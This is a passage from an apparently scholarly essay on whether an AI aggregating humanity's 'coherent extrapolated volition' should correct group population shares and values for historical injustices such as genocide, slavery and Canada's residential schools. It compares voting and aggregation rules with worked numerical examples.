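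The slave trade also differs from a massacre because many of its victims survived and had children, whose descendants in Brazil, Jamaica and the United States are alive to be counted. If "Africans" means people who live in Africa, the group lost all the victims and their descendants. If it means people of African descent, the group lost those who died in the raids, on the ships and on the plantations, along with the children they would have had.

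### Missing women

Sex-selective abortion and the neglect of girls have reduced the number of women alive, mainly in China and India. The economist Amartya Sen estimated in 1990 that more than 100 million women were missing, and the UN Population Fund put the number at about 140 million in 2020. Demographers make these estimates by comparing the actual ratio of women to men with the ratio they would expect if families treated girls and boys alike.

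The loss of 140 million women is more than twice the present Indigenous population of the Americas, but women are already slightly less than half of humanity, and adding the missing women would raise their share of the count by less than one percentage point. This estimate is also more reliable than the others, because biology keeps the sex ratio at birth within narrow limits and there is no similar constraint on the size of a people.

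If soldiers kill half of a people, later generations of that people are likely to be smaller too. But a girl who dies of neglect would have had both sons and daughters. Her death leaves fewer people of both sexes in the next generation, so women's share of the population recovers once families stop discriminating.

Girls who died of neglect had lived, so they belong among the victims whom a count of the living leaves out. An aborted fetus never had any values to extrapolate, and people disagree about whether the abortion wronged anyone other than a woman whose family forced her into it. Anyone correcting for missing women would first have to decide whether to include both the neglected girls and the aborted fetuses.

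### Why the estimates get worse with time

No historian can say to within a tenth of a percentage point how fast a population that never existed would have grown, and small differences in growth build up. In his projections from 1950 back to 1850, Manning allows for an error of 0.1 percentage points in each decade's annual growth rate, which changes the result by about 10 percent in either direction over the century. Over the 534 years since 1492, the same error multiplies or divides the result by 1.7, which is why two rows of the table for the Americas differ by more than a billion people.

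Removing one event from history also means changing others. DellaPergola asks whether Israel would have come into being without the Holocaust, whether the Second World War would have happened, and whether the United States would have had its baby boom without the war. Each answer affects how many Jews there would have been. He thinks that without Israel, many Jews would have stayed in poor countries with high death rates, or in rich ones where they had few children and often married non-Jews. Removing the genocide could therefore remove some of the population growth that followed it. He concludes that no single alternative history is convincing, so he sets high and low limits. He called the analysis "obviously speculative" in the abstract of the original version, *Between science and fiction* (DellaPergola, 1996).

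For the Americas, there are several alternative histories to choose from. Potatoes and maize from the Americas later fed a good part of the population growth in Europe, Africa and China. Without any contact, Mexico would have had no smallpox, but Ireland would have had no potatoes, and the world's total population, on which every group's share depends, would be different. Baum seems to have in mind a world with contact and ordinary migration but no genocide. That matches the injustice better but is harder to calculate, because somebody has to decide how many Europeans would have crossed the Atlantic peacefully and how many children they would have had there.

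The calculation also requires a group that stays identifiable for the whole period. DellaPergola counts people who regard themselves as Jews, but the Nazis also murdered people of Jewish ancestry who did not regard themselves as Jews. His projections count only the births of children who grow up as part of the Jewish population, so he has to guess how many families would have assimilated. In Latin America, many people have both Indigenous and European ancestors. If they all counted as Indigenous, much of the shortfall would disappear by reclassification alone. If none of them did, the calculation would treat the child of a Spanish father and a Nahua mother as a loss to the mother's people, which is sometimes accurate but can also be insulting.

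A correction also needs a starting date. The Inca Empire grew by conquering its neighbours and was at its height shortly before the Spanish conquered it in 1533. A correction that starts in 1492 restores the Incas' numbers as they stood after their own conquests, so Baum's complaint about might and right applies to it too, with earlier victors. An earlier starting date covers more injustices but makes every other source of error worse.

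### Injustices that raised numbers

The wrongs discussed so far all made groups smaller, as did one that Baum mentions, the forced sterilization that many countries have used to hold down parts of their populations. But wrongs can also make a group larger. In the Americas, the clearest example is settlement on seized land. Figures by the economist Angus Maddison, which Manning reproduces, put the combined population of North America and Australasia at 11 million in 1820 and 176 million in 1950, a nearly sixteenfold increase during a period when the world's population grew less than two and a half times. Immigration explains much of this, and some of the migrants would have had children in Europe anyway. But cheap land allowed people to marry young and raise large families, and it was cheap because settlers or their governments had taken it from others. A calculation that adds the missing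 Indigenous people but still counts every settler's descendant corrects only part of the conquest's effect on the count.

Not every attempt to raise a group's numbers is unjust. Baum notes that Israel has long had a fertility policy aimed partly at keeping a Jewish majority, and he lists it as a way of influencing whose values a future AI would find. Encouraging people to have children is very different from forcing them to. Anyone who tries to separate just from unjust population growth will have to distinguish the two in dozens of countries.

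Forced births are even harder to correct for, because they can increase the size of the group that suffered them. Traders brought about 400,000 Africans to what is now the United States, and by 1860 nearly 4 million people were enslaved there. The law made an enslaved woman's child the property of her owner, so owners profited from births, and many used coercion and rape. Some of the people descended from those births would not exist if nobody had been enslaved. A correction that removed every effect of injustice on the headcount would therefore give black Americans less influence because of what slaveholders did to their ancestors.

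## How past injustice changed what survivors value

Canada's residential schools changed the headcount far less than the wrongs described so far did, but they greatly changed what the survivors valued. From the 1880s, the federal government paid churches to run these boarding schools for Indigenous children, and the last of them closed in the late 1990s. About 150,000 children attended. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada heard from more than 6,000 witnesses. Its 2015 report, *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future*, listed some 3,200 confirmed deaths, about 2 percent of the children, though the Commission thought the true number was higher. Most of the other children grew up, and CEV would give each of those still alive one share, like anyone else.

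### What the schools did

John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, told Parliament in 1883 that a child who went to school on a reserve still lived with parents he called savages and kept an Indian "mode of thought". He wanted the children somewhere their parents couldn't influence them. Staff at the residential schools cut the children's hair, separated brothers from sisters, punished children for speaking their own languages and taught them that their parents' beliefs were worthless. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that the schools were central to a policy of "cultural genocide", which it defined as destroying the structures and practices that allow a group to continue as a group.

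Canada's policy of assimilating Indigenous children through residential schools partly worked. The economist Donna Feir estimated in 2016 that attending a residential school made people more likely to finish high school and find work, but left them less connected to their culture as adults. In the 2021 census, about 237,000 of Canada's 1.8 million Indigenous people, or 13 percent, said they could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language.

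The schools weren't the only cause of these changes. Families moved to cities where English or French was more useful, and many people became Christians without anyone forcing them. Losing a language also doesn't automatically change what somebody cares about, since a Cree grandmother can explain in English what people owe to one another. But the schools kept children away for ten months of the year, which left her little chance to teach them.

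Anyone correcting for this would have to separate forced changes from ordinary ones, because everybody gets their values partly from other people. Baum regards ethics teaching and open debate as good ways of changing what people value. He objects to subjugation, forced assimilation and "re-education" because they favour whoever has money, political control and a willingness to use improper methods over whoever has the better arguments. By this test, a missionary who persuaded a grown man did nothing wrong, but one who beat a child for praying in Cree did. The man and the child might both hold the same faith for life, so the AI would need information about how each of them acquired it.

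### Wanting less and wanting something else

Philosophers often discuss values shaped by injustice as adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have fitted to what they can get. Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't notice he is doing this, unlike a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. Elster was criticizing the kind of theory that CEV belongs to, and he asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just social choice if a lack of options had already shaped those wants.

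In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have, and also people who never wanted it because they grew up without any idea that they could have it. She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less than the men earned and took this as the way things were. Nussbaum would judge such a life against a list of things that every human being should be able to do and be, whether or not the person asks for them.

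The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He quotes Amartya Sen's remark that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than a luckier person. An AI that learned from such people's preferences would be using data that reflect entrenched discrimination. Google DeepMind's summary of his argument (2020) adds that people lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that aligning an AI with people's choices is not enough, partly because preferences may be adaptive.

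The residential schools led some students to want less, and they also gave some students new desires. A former student who expects nothing from the government has lowered her hopes, but one who came to love the Catholic Mass wants something her great-grandparents didn't want at all. A test for lowered hopes would not detect this second kind of change.

It would be insulting to assume that a survivor's faith is a kind of damage. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against concluding that oppressed people can't judge their own lives. Someone who puts up with bad treatment may know exactly what she is giving up and have no better option. Khader criticizes only preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. She wants development workers to identify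 these preferences by talking to the people concerned. Coherent extrapolated volition would have to predict the outcome of such conversations for millions of people.

### What extrapolation starts from

Baum suggests that CEV might escape this problem. He writes that a system that measures people's actual values may be vulnerable to anyone who can alter those values, whereas CEV may face other forms of manipulation. He doesn't argue for this, but it is plausible where the damage consists of false beliefs. The people Gabriel describes mistakenly believe that they are entitled to nothing better, and CEV's "knew more" clause is supposed to remove mistakes. If a man's teachers told him that his ancestors had no laws, he can learn what the laws were and become angry about the lie without having had a different childhood.

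However, CEV adds this knowledge to a person's current mind. Yudkowsky insists that the extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self". He uses no outside standard of wisdom, so each person's own idea of wisdom determines which self counts as wiser, and that wiser self's idea of wisdom determines the next. Working out what the person would value if the injustice had never happened would require a different procedure.

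Suppose officials took a six-year-old Cree girl to a residential school in 1955. She is now in her late seventies, a devout Catholic who speaks only English and raised her children the same way. CEV would model what she would want if she knew what the school's records contain, had thought about them for years and perhaps had learned Cree. She might grieve for the language and keep her faith. If she had grown up at home, she might have followed her grandmother's ceremonies instead. These two versions of her could agree on every fact about the school and still want different things.

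Reflection can remove a value only if the value conflicts with something else in the person's mind. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred gives up on murder because he already believes that hatred never justifies killing. A woman sent away to an assimilationist school as a child may remember her mother crying on the day she left, and that memory might turn her against much of what the school taught her. If the school had taught her to remember her mother only with shame, the memory would be much less likely to change her values. Extrapolation therefore repairs assimilation best where the assimilation partly failed, and most of what the most thorough assimilators instilled would survive.

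CEV does have two ways to check a value before counting it. The AI can examine the history of a mind, as it does with Fred's, so it could discover that a belief began with beatings. Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the AI also asks whether Fred wants a desire to count before it works out his volition. The woman could say that nothing she learned out of fear should count. But she would decide this with a mind the school helped form, and she might instead say that the nuns did her a favour.

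Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that how people respond to information depends on their personalities, so the result depends on which version of a person gets informed. She also doubted that a person transformed by all this information would have any special authority over her former self. David Sobel had argued in 1994 that no single mind could sample many different lives and compare them fairly, because some experiences are possible only for people who haven't had certain others. The woman could learn everything about the life she lost, but she could no longer find out what it was like to live it without knowing any other.

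Under the 2004 rules of coherence, this could reduce her influence. If her conclusions depended on whether she talked to a priest or an elder first, Yudkowsky would call that spread. If she would be unhappy without the ceremonies but unhappy with herself for joining them, he would call that muddle. Both weaken a volition, so people whom a government has left torn between two cultures could count for less than people who never had to choose.

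A society can change its values without anyone reflecting on them. If one country conquers another, the great-grandchildren of the conquered may share the conquerors' values, but that isn't evidence that their ancestors would have reached those values by thinking. Slavery may be a different case. Many descendants of slave owners became egalitarians within a few generations, and an optimist might take this as a sign that the slave owners' own views wouldn't have survived education either. That may well be true, because slavery's defenders relied on false claims about the people they enslaved. But unless extrapolation would lead nearly everyone to the same values, it matters which people's minds the AI starts from.

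### The life she would have had

Asking what the woman would have valued if she had stayed home excludes the school's influence from the answer. The question makes sense for her because, before the school, she was already a particular six-year-old with parents, a language and a village. The AI would still have to decide what else to change, since radio, trade and willing converts would presumably have reached the village without the school. Her granddaughter has no such earlier point to go back to. If her grandparents met at the school, she would never have been born without it, so nobody can say what she would have valued.

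This procedure could also overrule living people. If an AI counted the values of a Cree traditionalist who never existed as the woman's own, it would be deciding for her which beliefs she ought to have had, as the school did. Khader's warning therefore applies to the AI too.

If the AI removed every effect of injustice on people's values, it would also remove much of their resistance to injustice, which hardly anyone would want to lose. Phil Fontaine, a First Nations leader from Manitoba, was determined to expose Canada's residential schools because he had attended one. He spoke publicly in 1990 about the abuse he had suffered there, and later helped negotiate the settlement that set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

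### Growing up together

The clause "had grown up farther together" would put the survivors in contact with everyone else. In the simulated years, the Cree woman could meet other former students and people who still speak the language. The AI could leave out influences that weren't worth extrapolating. Yudkowsky's example is that it needn't search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

She would also meet many outsiders. In the earlier example, killing reduced a people from a tenth of humanity to a hundredth. If everyone mixed at random, 99 of every 100 people a member met would be outsiders, compared with 90 if the killing had never happened. An outsider would meet one member in every hundred people instead of ten. The loss of numbers would therefore add to the change in values, since members would have far more to adapt to and far less chance to influence anyone else. The extrapolation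 could continue the assimilation that the schools began, without anyone using force.

Real people don't mix at random, and the AI could model communities that stay together and choose how much contact they have with outsiders. Yudkowsky doesn't say how the AI should decide whether to do this. He leaves the choice of which influences to exclude to humanity's combined volition, in which outsiders outnumber the members of these communities.

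### Whether Indigenous peoples value nature and the future more

Baum claims that Indigenous peoples tend to place greater intrinsic value on nonhumans and future generations. He cites two works on Indigenous approaches to technology, a 2018 chapter by Angie Abdilla and a 2020 position paper on Indigenous protocol and AI edited by Jason Edward Lewis. These works are good evidence that some Indigenous people hold such values, but they can't show how common the values are among those who didn't choose to write about technology and tradition. The position paper also rejects the idea of a single Indigenous perspective.

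There are about 476 million Indigenous people in 90 countries, according to the United Nations, and most live in Asia. International surveys don't help much in comparing their values with those of their neighbours, because the surveys usually draw national samples, which contain too few members of most Indigenous peoples.

In the 1990s, the anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Douglas Medin and their colleagues studied three groups who farmed the same lowland forest in Guatemala. The Itza' Maya, who had lived there longest, did the least damage, and they believed that forest spirits cared what happened to the plants and animals. The Q'eqchi' Maya, who had come from the highlands, did the most damage. The Ladinos, Spanish-speaking settlers of mostly mixed descent, fell in between and seemed to be learning from the Itza'. A survey that treated the two Maya peoples as one group would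 have averaged the farmers who did the least damage with those who did the most.

The Q'eqchi' had their own sacred places, but these were back in the highlands. Attachment to a particular forest may therefore explain more than ancestry does, and driving people off their land could destroy the outlook that Baum wants to restore.

The word "value" also covers attitudes that would lead to different policies. Many Inuit hunters say they respect the seals they kill, and Inuit organizations fought the European Union's 2009 ban on seal products, which animal-welfare groups had campaigned for. Under the Great Law of the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of nations in what is now New York State and Canada, leaders are to consider coming generations, including the unborn of the future nation. Many other peoples would also recognize this duty to one's own descendants, but it isn't quite the same as valuing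 all future people equally.

Baum's premise may be true of many particular peoples, but he hasn't established it for Indigenous peoples in general. His complaint about might making right doesn't depend on it. If killing members of a people shouldn't reduce that people's say, this is true whatever they valued, and a people who wanted to open a copper mine would have the same claim as one who wanted to protect the forest. Designers who gave extra weight only to the second would be choosing the values they liked, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls gerrymandering.

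## When changed numbers alter the result, and whether the result can correct them

A people's population losses change what the AI does only if its members' extrapolated volitions differ from everyone else's, and then only under some ways of combining volitions. Neither Yudkowsky nor Baum works through a case, so the two groups below are imaginary and the arithmetic about them is not taken from any source.

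### Two groups and a share for wild nature

Suppose that 100 people are alive, 95 in group A and 5 in group B, and that the split would have been 80 to 20 without a past massacre that killed nearly four-fifths of B and spared A. (The letters are reversed from the earlier massacre example, so A is now the larger group.) Suppose also that Baum's claim about Indigenous values is true of B. After extrapolation, everyone in A wants to leave 10 percent of the world's resources to wild nature, and everyone in B wants to leave 90 percent.

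One simple rule is to average what people want. With the current population, the average is 14 percent. If the massacre had never happened, it would have been 26 percent.

In symbols, let *s* be B's share of the population, and let *a* and *b* be the percentages that A and B want. The average is (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*, which equals *a* + *s*(*b* − *a*). If B's share were *s′* instead of *s*, the result would change by

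(*s′* − *s*) × (*b* − *a*).

The change in the result equals the change in B's share times the gap between the groups' extrapolated values. Here that is 0.15 × 80, or 12 percentage points. If A and B both came to want 30 percent after learning more, the gap would be zero, and the AI would leave 30 percent to nature whether B had 5 members or 20.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much correcting the shares would change the result in the historical cases. Depending on the assumptions, Indigenous Americans' share of humanity is between 0.7 and about 21 percentage points lower than it would have been. If their extrapolated values differed from everyone else's by 80 points, as B's do from A's, correcting the shares would move the average by between 0.6 and 17 points. With a 20-point gap, it would move by between 0.1 and 4 points. DellaPergola's highest projection adds only 2.6 people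 per 1,000 to the Jewish share, so even an 80-point gap would move the average by 0.2 points.

How the groups come to agree also matters. If both learn that forests collapse when people leave them less than 30 percent, they will settle on 30 percent however many people each group has. But people also drift towards what those around them think. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which people keep replacing their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. If all opinions get equal weight, all 100 people end up at 14 percent with the present numbers and at 26 percent with the others. An AI that looked only at their final opinions would find unanimity in both cases, and nothing would seem to need correcting.

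Partial drift causes a similar problem. Suppose B's members meet so many outsiders during the extrapolation that they come down from 90 percent to 50, while A doesn't move. The average is then 12 percent. If the AI waits until after the extrapolation to give B the 20 shares it would have had, the average rises to 18 percent, still well below 26. B's headcount affected both its members' views and their weight in the average, and adjusting the shares at the end corrects only the weight.

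### Medians, votes and strength of feeling

Other rules depend much less on group sizes than the average does. The median is the figure wanted by the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by the figure they want. In the example, it is 10 percent both times because A always has a majority.

Real groups aren't so uniform. If A's members were spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, the median would be 10.5 percent at present numbers and 12.5 percent at the corrected ones. The massacre would then shift the result by 2 points, compared with 12 under averaging. Majority voting usually leads to the median in a case like this, because more than half of the voters prefer it to any higher or lower figure. The massacre therefore takes very little from B under majority rule, but only because B would have received very little even without the massacre.

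With three groups, a massacre can decide a majority vote that would otherwise have no clear winner. Baum describes the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, in which a group prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. If groups of 45, 30 and 25 people have rankings that form such a cycle, no option can beat both of the others. If killers then murder 20 members of the smallest group, the largest has 45 of the remaining 80 votes and its first choice wins, even if nobody in the largest group was involved in the killing.

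Strength of feeling can matter more than any of this. Suppose the question is whether to leave a forest alone. B says yes and A says no, but each member of B cares ten times as much as each member of A. If votes are weighted by strength of feeling, A wins today by 95 to 50. At the corrected shares, B wins by 200 to 80.

| Rule | 95 and 5 | 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 14% | 26% |
| Median, with A all at 10% | 10% | 10% |
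| Median, with A spread from 0% to 20% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| One vote each on the forest | A wins, 95 to 5 | A wins, 80 to 20 |
| Votes weighted by strength | A wins, 95 to 50 | B wins, 200 to 80 |

Under this last rule, B wins if the ratio of its members' strength of feeling to that of A's members is greater than the ratio of A's population to B's. The population ratio is 19 today and would have been 4 without the injustice. For a people whom conquerors reduced from a tenth of humanity to a hundredth, it rises from 9 to 99 if everyone else is on the other side.

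A designer using this rule would have to compare how strongly different people feel. Baum points out that this is hard, partly because many people hold "protected" or "sacred" values that they refuse to trade for anything. His example is one person who thinks nobody may pollute heavily and another who thinks nobody may restrict how people drive. An AI could find that both feel infinitely strongly, in opposite directions. The designer could set a maximum strength, but that would misrepresent anyone who really would not trade their values for anything, such as a people who regard a forest as sacred.

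A points budget avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose everyone has ten points to divide among ten questions. If A's members spread their points evenly and B's members put all of theirs on the forest, A again wins 95 to 50 today, and B again wins 200 to 80 at the corrected shares. This doesn't require measuring feelings, but B gives up any say in the other nine questions in exchange for its influence on the forest. B loses today even with all ten points from each member, while at the corrected shares it could win with just over four from each and have nearly six left for other questions.

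### Where CEV falls among these rules

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a strong preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak one held by 60 percent, which puts CEV among the rules that count strength of preference. He gives no formula. If strength were simply multiplied by numbers, the 10 percent would have to care more than six times as much to prevail. If killers then reduced them to 1 percent of the remaining population, the 60 percent would become 66 percent, and the surviving minority would have to care more than 66 times as much.

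They might have more success blocking a plan than asking for one. Yudkowsky would have the AI listen more readily to a "no" than to a "yes", especially when the selves it consults are far removed from present ones. He imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant descendants will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the AI treats clearing a forest as destruction, B has the advantage because B is the one saying no. If it treats leaving the forest alone as a plan that humanity has to agree on, A is the one saying no and has the advantage instead. Yudkowsky doesn't say how to decide between these two descriptions.

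The AI might also find no coherent answer about the forest and leave the matter to people, as it would with pizza toppings. That would favor whoever owns the forest, since the owner would then decide. Massacres have often come with the seizure of land, so B could lose both its votes and its land to the same conquest, and an AI that stayed out of the dispute would leave the loss of land uncorrected.

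The correction matters for close questions and for those where a small group cares intensely. It doesn't affect decisions on which nearly everyone agrees. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might do enough good if it could be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people, fully extrapolated, would support some emergency measure. If 80 percent of the present population supported a measure, correcting the shares would lower its support only to 67 percent, even if everyone in B opposed it.

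However, Yudkowsky demoted these rules in the same essay, so CEV's first version may not use them. He says he would like to live in a world where people have to compromise when they write rules, but not when they write the rules for making rules. The share each group gets is a rule for making rules, so B might have only its votes on that question, however strongly it felt.

Arbital later compares CEV with Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which a group can concentrate its limited influence on what it cares about most. Yudkowsky's example is that vegans shouldn't have to seize control of the AI to protect animals. He thinks most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence had made everyone rich, so a small part of the population that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. He also argues that it is fair for the vegans to use some of their bargaining strength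 on this if the majority doesn't share their view. B is in much the same position if A's members don't much want the forest for anything else. But B can object that it has to bargain from a minority position because A killed its members, an objection vegans usually can't make.

### Hostile minorities

In the version of the parliament that Arbital adopted, the delegates bargain as if a random draw would settle the vote, although the AI never holds the draw. With people like A and B, this works much like averaging. A draw would give a 95 percent chance of leaving 10 percent to nature and a 5 percent chance of leaving 90 percent. The average is 14 percent, and the delegates could agree on a figure near that. At the corrected shares, they would agree on a figure nearer 26 percent.

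Cederborg objects that the imaginary draw gives enormous power to even a tiny group who sincerely want to hurt everyone else. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), the group are fanatics who want heretics punished, and the heretics accept a lesser punishment to avoid the draw. He argues that this lesser punishment can be almost arbitrarily terrible, as long as the AI can find a much worse one.

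Correcting the headcount would hardly help. If one of A's 95 members is such a fanatic, the others would prefer almost any deal to the draw once the AI can think of a punishment more than 99 times as bad as their best outcome is good. The corrected shares would give the fanatic slightly less than one vote in a hundred and raise that threshold to about 118 times, but an AI that could think of the first punishment could surely think of one that bad too.

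Designers also can't simply drop the imaginary draw. Cederborg says that this would let any solid majority, however narrow, do whatever it liked to everyone else. He suggests changing which preferences count. If a preference is about a particular person, whom he calls Steve, the AI should ignore it unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. This rule would protect everyone regardless of their group's size, so the last five members of a people would be as well protected as five million.

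This would stop the fanatics, but it might not stop people who do harm out of kindness. Some of the officials and missionaries who ran Canada's residential schools sincerely believed they were saving the children, and concern for a person's well-being is enough to pass Cederborg's test even if that person objects. He could reply that forcing a child to give up her language doesn't count as concern on any sensible reading, though many people once thought it did. The rule also doesn't cover B's wish to protect wild nature, because a forest isn't a person, so numbers would still matter there.

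Adding up everyone's satisfaction has a similar weakness. In a 2024 comment under *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg imagines a religious group, one person in a thousand, whose members accept no compromise about how the world should be. The AI scores each person's satisfaction and picks the world with the highest total. For example, suppose scores run from 0, for the worst world the AI can devise for that person, to 1, for the best. Each believer scores the world described in the sacred texts at 1 and every other world at 0. Because the worst world is so awful, the believers' world might lower everyone else's score by only a thousandth of a point each. Among 1,000 people, the 999 others lose 0.999 points in total and the one believer gains 1, so the AI picks the believers' world.

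So giving more weight to strong feelings is a poor way to make up for a people's lost numbers. It could help survivors who care intensely about one thing, but it would help an uncompromising sect just as much, even if the sect had suffered nothing. It would do least for people who are willing to compromise, or who have learned from a long history of defeat to expect little.

### Leaving the correction to a second round

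If the first version counts the wrong people, Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated people change the rule, as with Szilard. In 2004, he accepted that a collective procedure might wrong infants by overriding their individual volitions, but said that "the majority of extrapolated volitions will correct my folly" if so. He never discussed a past massacre, but the same reply applies. If B ought to have 20 shares instead of 5, the 100 living people can vote to give B 20 shares in the next round.

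Suppose the correction needs 51 votes to pass. All five members of B vote for it, so it needs 46 of A's 95 votes, or 48 percent. If B already had its corrected share of 20 votes, the correction would need only 31 of A's 80 votes, or 39 percent. The next table also covers stricter rules, because Yudkowsky later required a supermajority to add the dead.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Needed from A at 95 and 5 | Needed from A at 80 and 20 |
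|---|---|---|
| 51 | 46 of 95 (48%) | 31 of 80 (39%) |
| 67 | 62 of 95 (65%) | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| 80 | 75 of 95 (79%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |

If more than 48 percent of A support the correction, it has the 51 votes it needs whether or not the massacre happened, and if fewer than 39 percent do, it fails in both cases. Between these figures, the correction fails only because of the massacre it is meant to correct.

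For many real peoples, this range would be narrow. Indigenous Americans, at 0.7 percent of humanity, would need the support of 49.6 percent of everyone else for a simple majority. If their share were 1.4 percent, they would need 49.3 percent, and even at 12.6 percent they would need about 43 percent. Other people's views would therefore almost entirely determine whether they got their correction.

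Extrapolated people would probably be sympathetic, because they would know about the massacre in far more detail than most people do now and would be closer to the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky recalls that black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus not long before he was born, and he wants the AI to extrapolate far enough to find the "gasp of horrified realization" when people see that something ordinary today is a crime. Counting the survivors of a massacre as if nothing had happened might be such a practice.

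But members of A would also know how much they would lose through the correction. Each wants to leave 10 percent to nature, and under averaging the correction would raise the result from 14 percent to 26 percent. If the two groups wanted nearly the same thing, A would give up almost nothing by voting for the correction, but the correction would then make almost no difference. The further apart the groups are, the more the correction matters to B, and the more A has to give up by voting for it.

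Australian majorities have both approved and rejected constitutional changes concerning Indigenous people. In 1967, nearly 91 percent of voters approved a change that, among other things, removed a clause excluding Aboriginal people from official population counts. In 2023, about 60 percent rejected the Voice, an Indigenous body that would have advised parliament. Indigenous people made up about 3 percent of the electorate. If all of them and about 40 percent of other voters had voted yes, Indigenous people would have needed to be around a sixth of the electorate to produce a national majority (a referendum also needs a majority of the states). The two proposals were very different, and neither electorate had the knowledge that CEV would supply. But some opponents of the Voice objected to giving any citizens a separate body because of their ancestry, and learning more history wouldn't necessarily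 change their minds.

The same is true of A. Everyone in it could know exactly what happened to B, condemn it, and still disagree about whether living people should count unequally because of it. The fallback filter described on Arbital, which discards the parts of people's minds that would ignore others if they had unchecked power, wouldn't remove this disagreement, because someone can care about B's members and still think each living person should count once.

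A's opinion may also depend on B's numbers, because the two groups will meet less often during the extrapolation if B is smaller. The psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed more than 500 studies in 2006 and found that contact between groups usually reduces prejudice, so fewer meetings might mean less support for B among A. But majorities sometimes feel more threatened by larger minorities. If the loss of contact has the stronger effect, the massacre has reduced A's votes for B as well as B's own votes.

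### When each electorate approves of itself

The vote on B's share is circular, because the AI has to give B a share before it can count the votes that decide what that share should be. Baum objects to this kind of circularity, which Prasad, another writer on AI, calls the "democratic imposition problem".

Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of problem. He says you can't ask how you would define "flongy", a made-up word, if you were flongier, because you would need the definition to know which self to ask. But he thinks the AI can define wisdom step by step, with each wiser self choosing the next definition, until the answer stops changing. The AI could set shares the same way. It would start with the living, let them choose the shares for the next round, and repeat the vote until an electorate chose to keep its own shares.

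This works if every starting point leads to the same result, but different starting points may lead to different results. Suppose 42 of A's 95 members, or 44 percent, support the correction, along with all five members of B. The correction gets 47 of 100 votes and fails, so the shares stay at 95 and 5. If the AI instead starts from 80 and 20, the same 44 percent of A provides about 35 votes and B provides 20. The correction then gets about 55 votes and stays in place. Nobody in either electorate is mistaken about history, but each votes to keep the shares it started with, so repeating the vote changes nothing.

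Smaller steps might change the outcome. If 46 members of A would accept raising B's share to 12, that proposal would pass with 51 votes. With the shares at 88 and 12, the 44 percent of A who want the full correction would have about 39 votes, and B's 12 would bring the total to about 51, a bare majority. But extrapolated voters are supposed to be good at looking ahead, so those who oppose the full correction would see that the first step leads to it and could vote against that step.

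Yudkowsky allowed for several stable end points in 2004. He thought the AI might survey them, perhaps by extrapolating what humane philosophers would think, and see whether one stood out as best. If none did, his answer was "Okay. Whatever", provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live. That seems reasonable if everyone would be happy with either end point, but it is less satisfying for B, whose members would get 14 percent for wild nature at one end point and 26 percent at the other. Asking philosophers doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to choose them, and B would have supplied more of them if it had been larger.

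His usual reason for keeping moral rules out of the first version is that programmers get them wrong. He guesses that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be mistaken. He particularly wants to avoid steps that people can't reverse. For example, he rejects a first version based on separate individual volitions because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back.

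A correction to the shares wouldn't be irreversible in that way. With shares of 80 and 20, A could still repeal the correction with 51 of its 80 votes. A's members could overrule the programmers whichever starting shares the programmers chose, but that choice decides which side has to persuade them. Supporters of the correction have to persuade 48 percent of A to adopt it if the AI starts with 95 and 5, while opponents have to persuade 64 percent of A to repeal it if the AI starts with 80 and 20. The programmers have to choose before anyone votes, so they need a reason that doesn't depend on the vote, such as a claim that B's living members have on everyone else.

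## Whether a correction is owed to people now alive

In 1988, the United States apologized to the Japanese Americans it had interned during the Second World War and awarded $20,000 to each survivor. Those payments went to the victims themselves. In *Reparations for Historic Injustice*, Frigault (2019) lists harder American cases, such as the violent displacement of Native Americans and the enslavement of Africans, and asks whether living members of the wronged groups have any claim because of those wrongs or their continuing effects.

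Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated whether people now alive are owed a correction for historical injustice, nearly always with land, wages or money in mind. They weren't writing about CEV, so their arguments justify giving extra weight to a massacred people only if a say in humanity's future is similar enough to land, wages or money for the same reasoning to apply.

### Nozick's principle of rectification

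In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, by taking something nobody owned or by receiving it as a gift or in a sale. If somebody stole, cheated or enslaved along the way, a further principle of rectification applies. Under this principle, the history of the injustice is used to estimate what people would have held if nobody had committed it, and actual holdings are brought into line with that estimate. Nozick knew of no thorough treatment of how to do this and left open how far back to go.

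In his complaint about Indigenous numbers, Baum likewise compares the actual population with the one that would have existed. Nozick suggests handling uncertainty by taking the expected value over the possible alternatives. For Indigenous Americans, equal odds on the earlier estimates of 1.4, 4.1 and 12.6 percent of humanity would give a target of about 6 percent, but nothing in the historical record supports equal odds.

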